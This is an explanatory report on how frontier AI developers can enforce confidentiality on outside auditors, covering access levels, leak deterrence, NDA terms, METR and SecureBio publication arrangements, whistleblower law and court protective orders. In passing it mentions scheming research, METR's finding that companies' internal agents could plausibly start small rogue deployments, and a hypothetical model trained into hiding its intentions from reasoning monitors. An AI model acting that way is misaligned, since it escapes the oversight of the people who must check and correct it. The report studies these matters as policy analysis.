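# Enforcing confidentiality on outside auditors of frontier AI systems

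## What outside auditors see and what enforcing secrecy means

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, called frontier developers, test their own models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and many also let outside auditors do some of the testing. These auditors may work with a model before its release and may read unpublished internal documents. In exchange, they accept a confidentiality duty, which bars them from disclosing what they receive and usually from using it for anything other than the audit. Enforcing that duty means whatever a developer, a court or a professional body can do to make auditors keep it, and to limit the harm when one of them does not.

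Outside auditors include civil servants, employees of small nonprofits and doctoral students, who have very different things to lose if they leak confidential information. METR measures how far an AI system can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer never intended. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity tests, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing for safety and security. Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes this range of auditors. It is a study for RUSI, a British defence think tank,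 that drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. University researchers and commercial assurance firms also do such work.

### What auditors receive and what a leak would cost

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. An auditor with black-box access can only put questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or some of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples.

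Casper and colleagues also define "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy it, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents and context such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have many documents but no access to the weights, or the reverse. The borders between levels remain unsettled. Hurel and colleagues count some fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it one level higher.

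Auditors want deeper access because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a black-box tester can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot show that no such input exists. With the internals, auditors can search for failures far more efficiently, and with fine-tuning they can bring back harmful abilities that the developer's safety training has only hidden. This deeper access is also more valuable to a thief than black-box access.

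| What the auditor holds | Usual access | What a leak could cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model to query | Black-box | Rivals learn its abilities early; outsiders who get the login can look for ways around its safeguards | Mostly the developer |
| Raw reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) and word probabilities | Grey-box | Training material for a cheaper imitation | The developer |
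| Risk assessments and internal test results | Grey-box or white-box, or documents alone | Embarrassment and legal trouble; a guide to the harmful tasks the model does well | The developer, sometimes the public |
| Security details | White-box, or documents alone | A plan for a break-in | The developer and its customers |
| Weights | White-box | A working copy that nobody can recall | The developer and the public |

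Weights are the worst thing to lose because the harm reaches people who had no part in the arrangement. The developer loses much of what it spent on research and training, and everyone else faces a model whose safeguards a new owner can remove. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. A developer deciding how much to spend on binding its auditors has much less reason to count the public's loss than its own.

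Black-box access carries risk too. In 2025 OpenAI stated that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as a form of model theft, and it needed no access beyond what OpenAI sold to customers. They also concede that some of the threats they list are hypothetical, partly because developers disclose few incidents. Nobody outside the industry can currently measure how often auditors leak.

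### The question from 2024

Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors more than black-box access and addressed the objection that auditors would leak. Their answers included letting auditors work through an interface that never releases the weights, or giving them full access in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Developers already use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to restrain their own staff and could adapt these for visiting auditors. But Casper and colleagues were unsure whether, without "external legal structures", developers could get auditors to follow the protective rules as well as employees do.

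Casper and colleagues express the doubt in one sentence and offer no evidence for or against it. They do not define "external legal structures" either, but their next paragraph, on financial auditing, makes the meaning fairly clear. Financial auditors are restrained partly by private measures, which are training, non-disclosure clauses, and terms of engagement written for the particular client. Other restraints apply whatever the contract says. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for every registered auditor, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on independence, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acts against those who exploit financial information for personal gain. Casper and colleagues thought that with this type of enforcement, AI auditors might pose no more risk than a developer's own employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit.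 AI auditing had only the private measures, and how well those work alone is an open question.

When they wrote, the publicly known outside audits had involved black-box access and a few documents, such as the summary sheets developers publish with their models. Since then, calls for deeper access have gained official backing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means, and that some developers still give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

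Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found in January that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. They propose four levels of assurance, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest, AAL-1, already matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Their full vision also covers training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor who had seen all that would know more about a developer than most of its engineers do. Brundage and colleagues observe that the contracts granting such access are negotiated case by case and that the public rarely sees their terms.

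### Four kinds of breach

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access largely by technique: model theft, model tampering, use of stolen credentials, and accidental exposure. Motive matters more for enforcement, because the threat of punishment deters only people who consider it before acting.

People can breach confidentiality through carelessness. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone with the link, and Business Insider found it. The folder held guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's AI. Hurel and colleagues know of no evidence of malicious use. The contractor was a supplier, not an auditor, but an auditor with a shared drive could make the same mistake.

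People who deliberately disclose confidential information to the public may be motivated by conscience, credit, a grudge or a belief that models should be free to all. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta's protections were inadequate. That describes Meta's role, but whoever uploaded the files presumably did so deliberately, so a developer that wanted to prevent a similar leak would have to consider how to deter uploaders as well as how to secure its download page. The law protects some deliberate disclosures, such as a report of wrongdoing to an authority, even where a contract forbids them.

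In theft and espionage, an outsider, either a criminal group or a state, wants the material for itself. The auditor may be working for the thief or may only have failed to keep the thief out. In August 2025 attackers stole digital access tokens belonging to a Salesloft chatbot, which many firms had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to take large volumes of data. If the same happened to an auditor, enforcement would have to deal with both the thief, who may be out of reach, and the auditor, who may have done nothing worse than use a weak password.

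An evaluator may use a developer's secrets to help a competitor without any visible leak. She might test one developer's model, then advise or join another and bring along what she learned about a training method that worked. This damage falls under Hurel and colleagues' category of "capability reconstruction", in which a rival learns enough about the process to build something similar without access to the weights. The evaluator may not be sure which of her knowledge is general expertise and which is the first developer's secret.

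### Four jobs

Enforcing confidentiality requires preventing breaches, detecting them and tracing them to a source, punishing whoever is responsible, and containing the damage. Punishment alone, the everyday meaning of enforcement, is not enough because it does not make leaked information secret again.

Of the four jobs, prevention comes first in time. It includes showing auditors less, showing them material only where they cannot take it away, and closing their accounts when the work ends (Hurel and colleagues list access that continues after it is needed as a separate risk). It is the only job that works equally well whether an auditor would leak through carelessness, on principle or through corruption.

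Detection means noticing that information has leaked, and attribution means establishing who leaked it. Attribution is often harder, because dozens of employees and two or three outside organisations may have read a risk assessment by the time it reaches a newspaper. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some material with only part of an audit team, on the developer's site and under a restrictive NDA. This helps prevent leaks, and it also reduces the number of people who could be responsible for one.

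Punishing a leak requires knowing who was responsible. The penalty can be money damages, lost work, a lost licence or, where a court order is in force, a fine or prison for contempt. Containing a leak does not require knowing its source, but how much containment can achieve depends on the secret. A developer can change a stolen password within minutes and repair an exposed security flaw within days or weeks. A launch date loses its value on the day of the launch. Model weights stay available once they are on a file-sharing network. The case for putting effort into prevention is therefore strongest where auditors have the deepest access, such as white-box access, because suing after a leak is least adequate there.

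### When a sanction deters

The economics of law enforcement supplies a simple condition for when punishment prevents a deliberate breach. Let *p* be the chance that the developer identifies the person responsible, *q* the chance that a sanction follows once it has done so, *S* the size of that sanction to the person who suffers it, and *G* the gain that the person expects from the breach. The breach is a bad bargain when

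*p* × *q* × *S* > *G*

In an invented example, a rival offers an auditor $50,000 for a training method, and the auditor would lose $500,000 if punished. If the chance of identification is 30% and the chance of a sanction after that is 50%, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $75,000, so the sale is unprofitable. If the chance of identification falls to 10%, the expected loss drops to $25,000 and the sale becomes profitable. To deter it by raising the sanction alone, the developer would need a sanction above $1 million, which is more than most individual researchers could ever pay. Because the terms multiply, a huge penalty clause achieves little if either probability is close to zero.

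Several sanctions can add up. If the same person risks a damages claim, dismissal and the loss of future contracts, each has its own *q* and *S*, and the left side becomes *p* × (*q*₁*S*₁ + *q*₂*S*₂ + *q*₃*S*₃). Because *p* multiplies every term, better attribution strengthens every sanction.

The condition also shows why the three deliberate breaches are hard to deter for different reasons. Using the information to help a competitor keeps *p* low because nothing appears in public. A spy for a foreign state can keep *q* low by leaving the country before anyone looks. A person who discloses from conscience may sign her own name to the disclosure, which sets *p* to 1, and go ahead anyway, because her *G* is not a sum of money and she has already accepted *S*. When the auditor is an organisation, the firm signs the contract and faces the claim while an employee gets the gain, so the threat works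 only as far as the firm passes it on. In every case, deterrence depends on the odds as the would-be leaker sees them, so a developer that traces leaks well but never tells anyone gets little benefit from it.

None of this reaches accidents. The condition compares the two sides of a choice, and a person who leaves a folder open has not chosen to leak and expects no gain from it. Raising *S* changes nothing at the moment of the mistake. What it can change is how much care people take beforehand. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of an accidental leak from *a* to *b*. A self-interested auditor takes the precaution when

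(*a* − *b*) × *p* × *q* × *S* > *c*

If the expected sanction is still $75,000 and a $2,000 security measure would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%, the measure saves the auditor only $750 a year in expected punishment. She therefore skips it, even if a leak would cost the developer tens of millions of dollars. A sanction large enough to deter an auditor from selling secrets can be far too small to make her take ordinary precautions. Heavy punishment for honest mistakes also gives her a reason to keep quiet about a lost laptop while the developer could still change the passwords. To prevent careless leaks, it makes more sense to require the precaution itself, or to ensure that the auditor holds no confidential material she could lose.

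### The White House Accord

These questions are about to become practical for most of the leading AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies commit to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether it works, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

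The companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, agreed on dates later, when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each would set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to announce a roadmap for technical controls by the same date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a first board review. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

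The Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the National Law Review listed much the same gaps and added that the Accord creates no duty to publish results.

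The published accounts of the Accord's four layers mention no term on what auditors must keep confidential, and neither do the reported commitments of 3 December. The National Law Review mentions confidentiality once, as something for which regulators could set minimum standards if the Accord ever became law. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) describes a separate voluntary scheme, under a June 2026 executive order, that lets developers give the US government access to frontier models for thirty days before release. If the blogger Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) is right, that scheme has confidentiality terms, but they apply to testing by the government, not by the private auditors whom the six companies must now find. Those auditors' duty of secrecy will depend on what each company writes into its contract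 before the end of the month.

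## What a confidentiality duty may and may not forbid

Each company that engages an outside auditor under the Accord has to decide which information the auditor must keep secret, which acts the duty forbids, how long it lasts and which exceptions apply. Ordinary commercial NDAs cover the same matters, but they are harder to settle for an audit because an auditor usually wants to publish something about the company, while a supplier rarely does.

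### The terms of the duty

Source code, internal memos and unreleased models clearly belong to the developer, and an auditor has them only because the developer shared them. It is less clear who owns the test results, notes and opinions that she produces herself. A clause covering "all information relating to the model" includes them, so she needs permission to state her own conclusions. If the clause covers only non-public information that the developer supplied, she can publish her conclusions as long as they do not reveal that information.

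A contract can protect much more than trade secrets. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A training method can meet that test, but an NDA may also cover information that usually does not, such as an embarrassing email.

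The duty normally forbids disclosure, use and retention. Disclosure includes telling a colleague at the auditor's own firm who is not on the project. Use includes advising a rival on the basis of the information, even if the adviser never reveals it. A ban on retention requires the auditor to return or destroy what she holds when the work ends. This is the best protection against a later accidental leak, but an auditor who has destroyed her notes cannot defend a finding that the developer disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a developer, warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. One solution is for the developer to keep a sealed set of working papers that neither side can alter.

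Commercial NDAs often protect ordinary information for a fixed number of years and trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. A single period works badly for an audit, because five years is much too long for a launch date and much too short for model weights that could still do harm.

Confidentiality duties usually exclude information that is already public through no fault of the auditor, that she already knew, that she lawfully got from someone else, or that she discovered independently. Independent discovery matters to evaluators because they also test publicly available models. Suppose an auditor finds a way around a model's safeguards before release, and a colleague who never saw the audit finds the same weakness in the public version. Their firm can publish the colleague's result. If the auditor finds it again herself, the developer will reasonably suspect that she knew where to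 look. Some technology contracts add a residuals clause, which lets people keep using general know-how that stays in their memory. Such a clause would help an evaluator who moves between competing developers and cannot tell her expertise from their secrets, but a developer may refuse to sign one for the same reason.

The last common exception is legal compulsion. An auditor may hand over her papers if a court demands them, but the contract normally requires her to warn the developer so that it can ask for a protective order. The 2006 leak of a drug maker's internal documents about Zyprexa violated such an order.

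Evaluators also need confidentiality, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has overlooked evaluators' need for privacy. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and it bars firms from training on any part of its evaluations.

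### Approval rights, bans on criticism and dangerous detail

Contracts and public statements often combine the confidentiality duty with restrictions that work differently. The duty alone forbids only the disclosure of protected information. A developer with a right to approve publication can also block a report for any other reason, such as disliking its conclusion. A right to redact is a way of carrying out the duty if the developer can remove only its own confidential information, but it amounts to a right to approve each sentence if the developer can remove whatever it likes.

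A non-disparagement clause bans criticism, including opinions and facts that are already public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such clauses or risk losing equity they had already earned, and OpenAI then dropped the practice. An auditor under a similar clause could not call a public model unsafe based on public evidence. That restriction protects no secret, so a confidentiality duty should not include it.

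The auditor should decide when to withhold dangerous technical detail, whatever the developer wants, because withholding it protects the public. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on Canada's innovation ministry site for an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends openness by default. It makes exceptions for test data that contains, for example, weapons instructions, and for methods of getting around safeguards. It recommends sending a working attack to the developer or a government institute, and telling the public only roughly how the test worked. It also recommends that evaluators hold back test questions that developers could otherwise train on. A developer cannot waive these limits, and they still apply after the contract ends.

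Developers often give both reasons at once. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but they call for different treatment, because commercial sensitivity usually fades as rivals catch up while a weapons recipe stays dangerous. Readers therefore need to know which reason applies to each redaction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, enacted in September 2025) already requires something similar of developers. When they redact the safety documents that the act makes them publish, they must describe the character of the redaction, justify it as far as the secret allows, and keep the full text for five years. That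 rule does not apply to an outside auditor's report.

### Who could block what

METR's agreements with developers have changed quickly, and they show how much it matters which of these rights a developer holds. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran half a year later with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, as notice.

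| Arrangement | Could the developer block the report? | What could it remove? | What readers learned about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently before clearing its information | Any non-public information about itself | Only removals that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
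| METR's review of Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Yes | Any part | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR's review of Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | No, under terms announced in October | Any non-public information | Whether there were removals, and which ones mattered to the conclusions |

The pilot's weak point was that a company could leave if it disliked where the work was heading, and METR could not tell readers that the company had ever taken part. METR listed this among its reasons for saying that it had not designed the pilot for "robust accountability". It also reported that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Even so, METR concluded in the public report that the companies' internal agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. If the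 four companies had had a right to approve the report, they could have blocked that conclusion.

Anthropic kept a veto for longer in some of its work with METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their engagement predated the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, which place evaluators in tiers with different rights. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.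 METR is in the top tier, with access close to that of the company's own risk staff and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier, which could undermine its own rules on redaction. It lets a developer read a report in advance and point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then redacts. Developers cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. But a developer that must approve a report can keep an unfavourable result unpublished by refusing the whole report. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic said it would consider wider publication rights after the current one.

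SecureBio says these rules are how it meets AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Under the standard's heading on protecting sensitive information, SecureBio's test is whether material is dangerous to publish or is protected intellectual property. AEF-1 also has independence requirements, for instance that the developer under evaluation did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's checklist covers only simultaneous employment. One evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the checklist answer was still "No". A rule against improper redactions depends on someone being willing to refuse them, and an evaluator hoping for a job at the company has a reason to give way.

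In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 people asked companies to narrow their NDAs and to accept only time-limited redactions. The permitted grounds would be intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, but not embarrassment. The signatories included Stephen Casper, first author of the 2024 paper that argued for giving auditors more than black-box access.

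All these terms govern what an auditor writes. A rule that covers only redactions would miss evidence that a developer leaves out of its own report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished internal tests and a staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

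### Disclosures that the law protects

The four laws that come up most often in discussions of AI whistleblowers differ in whether they cover an outside auditor or only the developer's own staff.

The broadest American protection is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016. It gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in sealed court filings. An auditor's employee qualifies because the immunity applies to any "individual". The section requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under federal trade-secret law from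 the person who should have received it.

The immunity has gaps. It does not mention claims for breach of contract, so a developer could still try to sue under the NDA, though a court might refuse to enforce a promise to hide a crime. An organisation is not ordinarily an "individual", so the nonprofit that signed the NDA is less protected than its employee. The section also does not protect disclosures to journalists or reports of something dangerous but legal.

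Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), nobody may impede an individual from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects outside auditors as much as employees. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that kept some of its clients, who were not employees, from approaching the SEC. The rule helps only when the secret bears on securities law, for example when a developer has misled investors about the safety of its product.

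The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach of listed EU laws through their work. It names the self-employed and people working under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so it covers most paid auditors. It defines a work-related context broadly enough that it probably covers unpaid evaluators too. Since August 2026 it has also applied to infringements of the EU's AI Act. People who had reasonable grounds to think a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach are not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause or disclosing trade secrets. The directive also protects the organisation they work for against retaliation, such as a cancelled contract. It covers public disclosure only in limited circumstances, chiefly when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and an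 evaluator testing an American model in California may struggle to invoke any of them.

SB 53 deals most directly with AI safety but protects auditors least. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop a "covered employee" from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the employee doesn't suspect that anyone broke the law. But the act, as passed, defines a covered employee as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who does the same work for METR is not the developer's employee. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees.

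None of the American laws protects an auditor who publishes her findings. She depends instead on a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or cut off people who test its models in good faith. Deb Raji, an experienced AI auditor, told a 2024 workshop that auditors lacked protection against retaliation, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing models.

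### Whether strict enforcement silences auditors

The case against strict enforcement starts from the purpose of an audit, which is to tell outsiders things that the developer would not. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders need to see the evidence behind an auditor's judgment, not just the judgment, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might escape human control. If that is right, keeping the evidence secret does harm even when the auditor's conclusion is published unchanged.

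The evidence for an unfavourable finding is often confidential. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

Critics add that an auditor who fears punishment will leave out anything that might count as a breach. The deterrence condition from the previous section can be used to estimate this effect. An auditor's report carries her name, so the chance of identifying her is 1. Suppose that a doubtful sentence is worth $5,000 to her in reputation, that there is a 5% chance a tribunal would find it confidential, and that the penalty is $500,000. Her expected loss from publishing it is 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000, so she deletes the sentence. A penalty large enough that it could deter someone from selling secrets also deters an honest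 auditor from publishing something that is 95% likely to be allowed.

The final premise is that cautious auditors mostly omit bad news, because a developer has little reason to pursue an auditor who discloses that a model did well. Readers therefore get too favourable a picture of the model.

The expected loss, however, depends as much on the chance of an adverse ruling as on the penalty. If the contract states clearly that the auditor's conclusions are hers, and the chance of a tribunal ruling against the sentence falls to 0.5%, the expected loss drops to $2,500 with the same penalty, and she publishes the sentence. Strict enforcement of a narrow, clear duty therefore discourages much less candour than strict enforcement of a vague one.

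Weaker penalties would not remove all the silence either. METR admitted that in the pilot, partly to keep good working relationships, it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Fear can also affect the people auditors need to interview. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that account. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

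Defenders of strict secrecy reply that, unless a law compels access, developers decide how much to give and will give little to people who might leak. Auditors who were free to publish would then have little to reveal. Two findings support this argument. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* reports that security concerns make many providers hesitant to grant deep access, and Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publications for fear of losing trade secrets.

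The reply justifies less than developers have asked for, though. If developers could grant access only in exchange for control over publication, the evaluators who see the most would have the least freedom to publish. At Anthropic, the tier with the narrowest access needs approval to publish, while METR, which sees the most, does not. Anthropic may trust METR more, or may have given way to public pressure in the autumn of 2026. Either way, a developer can open its internal systems to an auditor without holding a veto over her report, though it does need confidence that its secrets will stay secret.

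### An unflattering fact that is also a trade secret

METR's work on Anthropic this autumn came close to the hardest case. METR investigated how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it reviewed was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish that disagreement, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. thezvi complained about this redaction in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR disclosed that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions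 were missing.

This case gives both sides some support. Redaction removed evidence that outsiders would need to check METR's reasoning, which is the loss Cotra describes. But the bad news still became public, and Anthropic might never have shown METR the underlying data without a right to redact it.

In a harder hypothetical case, an auditor learns that a developer penalises its model during training for what the model writes in its reasoning. The method raised the model's scores and no rival knows about it, but it also taught the model to hide its intentions. The developer tells the public that it catches misbehaviour by monitoring that reasoning. A right to approve what the auditor publishes, or a ban on criticism, would let the developer stop her from saying anything. Under a narrow confidentiality duty, she could publish her conclusion that the monitoring is unreliable and withhold the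 training method. She might briefly delay publication so that the developer could repair the monitoring before anyone exploited the weakness.

If rivals could work out the method from the conclusion alone, the auditor could not publish even a redacted warning without revealing the secret, but she could turn to the authorities. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If she suspects that the claim about monitoring is such a statement, section 1833(b) lets her tell California's attorney general in confidence without liability under trade-secret law, even though SB 53's own whistleblower protection does not cover her. If the developer has made no public claim about monitoring and has broken no other law, she has no violation to report and the immunity does not apply. An employee of the developer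 who knew the same facts could still report the danger under SB 53 if it was serious enough. The auditor could safely report it only if her contract allowed confidential reports of danger to a public authority, and she would have to ask for that clause before signing.

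## Undertakings enforced by a court

An auditor who breaks an NDA breaks a promise to a company, and a court gets involved only if the company sues. The rules are stricter in litigation, where lawyers and expert witnesses regularly read their opponents' trade secrets under court orders, and the judge can fine or jail a person who leaks them. AI auditing had no such outside legal support when Casper and colleagues raised their question in 2024.

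### Three kinds of promise

The American version comes from discovery, the stage of a civil lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a protective order limiting who may see that material and what they may do with it. The rule expressly covers trade secrets and other confidential research. An expert witness is not a party to the case, so she signs a short form before seeing anything confidential. In one such form, which the drug company Eli Lilly quoted in a court filing, the signer agreed to obey the order, use the material only as the order allowed, and keep it secret after the case ended. She also accepted that the federal court in Brooklyn had jurisdiction over her and could punish her for contempt. The form adds few duties to those already in the order. It mainly serves to prove that she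 knew about the order and to give the court authority over her.

In England a person can make the promise directly to the court. A defendant facing an injunction may offer an undertaking instead, and breaking it is contempt of court, punishable by up to two years in prison. Experts may give similar undertakings to join a confidentiality ring, the small group allowed to read the most sensitive documents in a case. Anyone who receives documents through disclosure (the English name for discovery) may use them only for that case, unless the court gives permission, a document's owner and the party that disclosed it agree, or the document comes out at a public hearing. Lawyers call this the implied undertaking because it applies without an express promise, and rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules now sets it out.

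The exception for public hearings did not yet exist when Harriet Harman, a solicitor, let a journalist read Home Office documents that had already come out in open court. In 1982 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that she was in contempt. Britain changed the rule after she complained to the European Commission of Human Rights.

In Australia, the competition regulator (under section 87B of the Competition and Consumer Act) and the financial regulator (under section 93AA of the ASIC Act) can accept a written undertaking, typically from a company under investigation. If the company breaks it, the regulator can ask a court to order the company to comply, give up what it gained, or compensate people who lost money. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

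| Promise | Who receives it | What follows a breach | Does it need a lawsuit to exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | The developer | The developer can sue for damages or an injunction | No |
| Signed form under a US protective order | The court, through the parties | Sanctions or contempt in the same case | Yes |
| Undertaking to an English court | The court | Contempt | Yes |
| Undertaking to an Australian regulator | The regulator | The regulator asks a court for an order, and disobeying that order is contempt | No, but the regulator needs power over the subject |

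### How a protective order works

Whoever hands over a document marks it with a level of secrecy. New York and Presbyterian Hospital (2026), which the US Department of Justice is suing over competition, proposed two levels to the judge. In-house lawyers who had signed the required form would be able to read "Confidential" documents, while "Highly Confidential" ones would go only to outside lawyers, experts and a few others. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), which governs authors' copyright claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, has three levels and binds experts and anyone else who has notice of it. In the newspapers' parallel cases, source code falls under a separate order, according to the *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025).

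Stamping a document takes little effort, so parties overdo it. The hospital asked to stamp everything "Highly Confidential" at the start and to require the government to give a specific reason each time it wanted a document reclassified. OpenAI's use of its "attorneys' eyes only" label led to a dispute with news publishers that had reached the judge by July 2025 (Wang 2025, *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*). A good order therefore lets people contest a stamp. In the Zyprexa litigation, described below, anyone who disputed a stamp could write to the company, which had 20 days to answer. If they still disagreed, the company had 45 days from the challenge to ask the judge for a ruling, and it had to prove that the document deserved protection. If it did not ask in time, the stamp lapsed.

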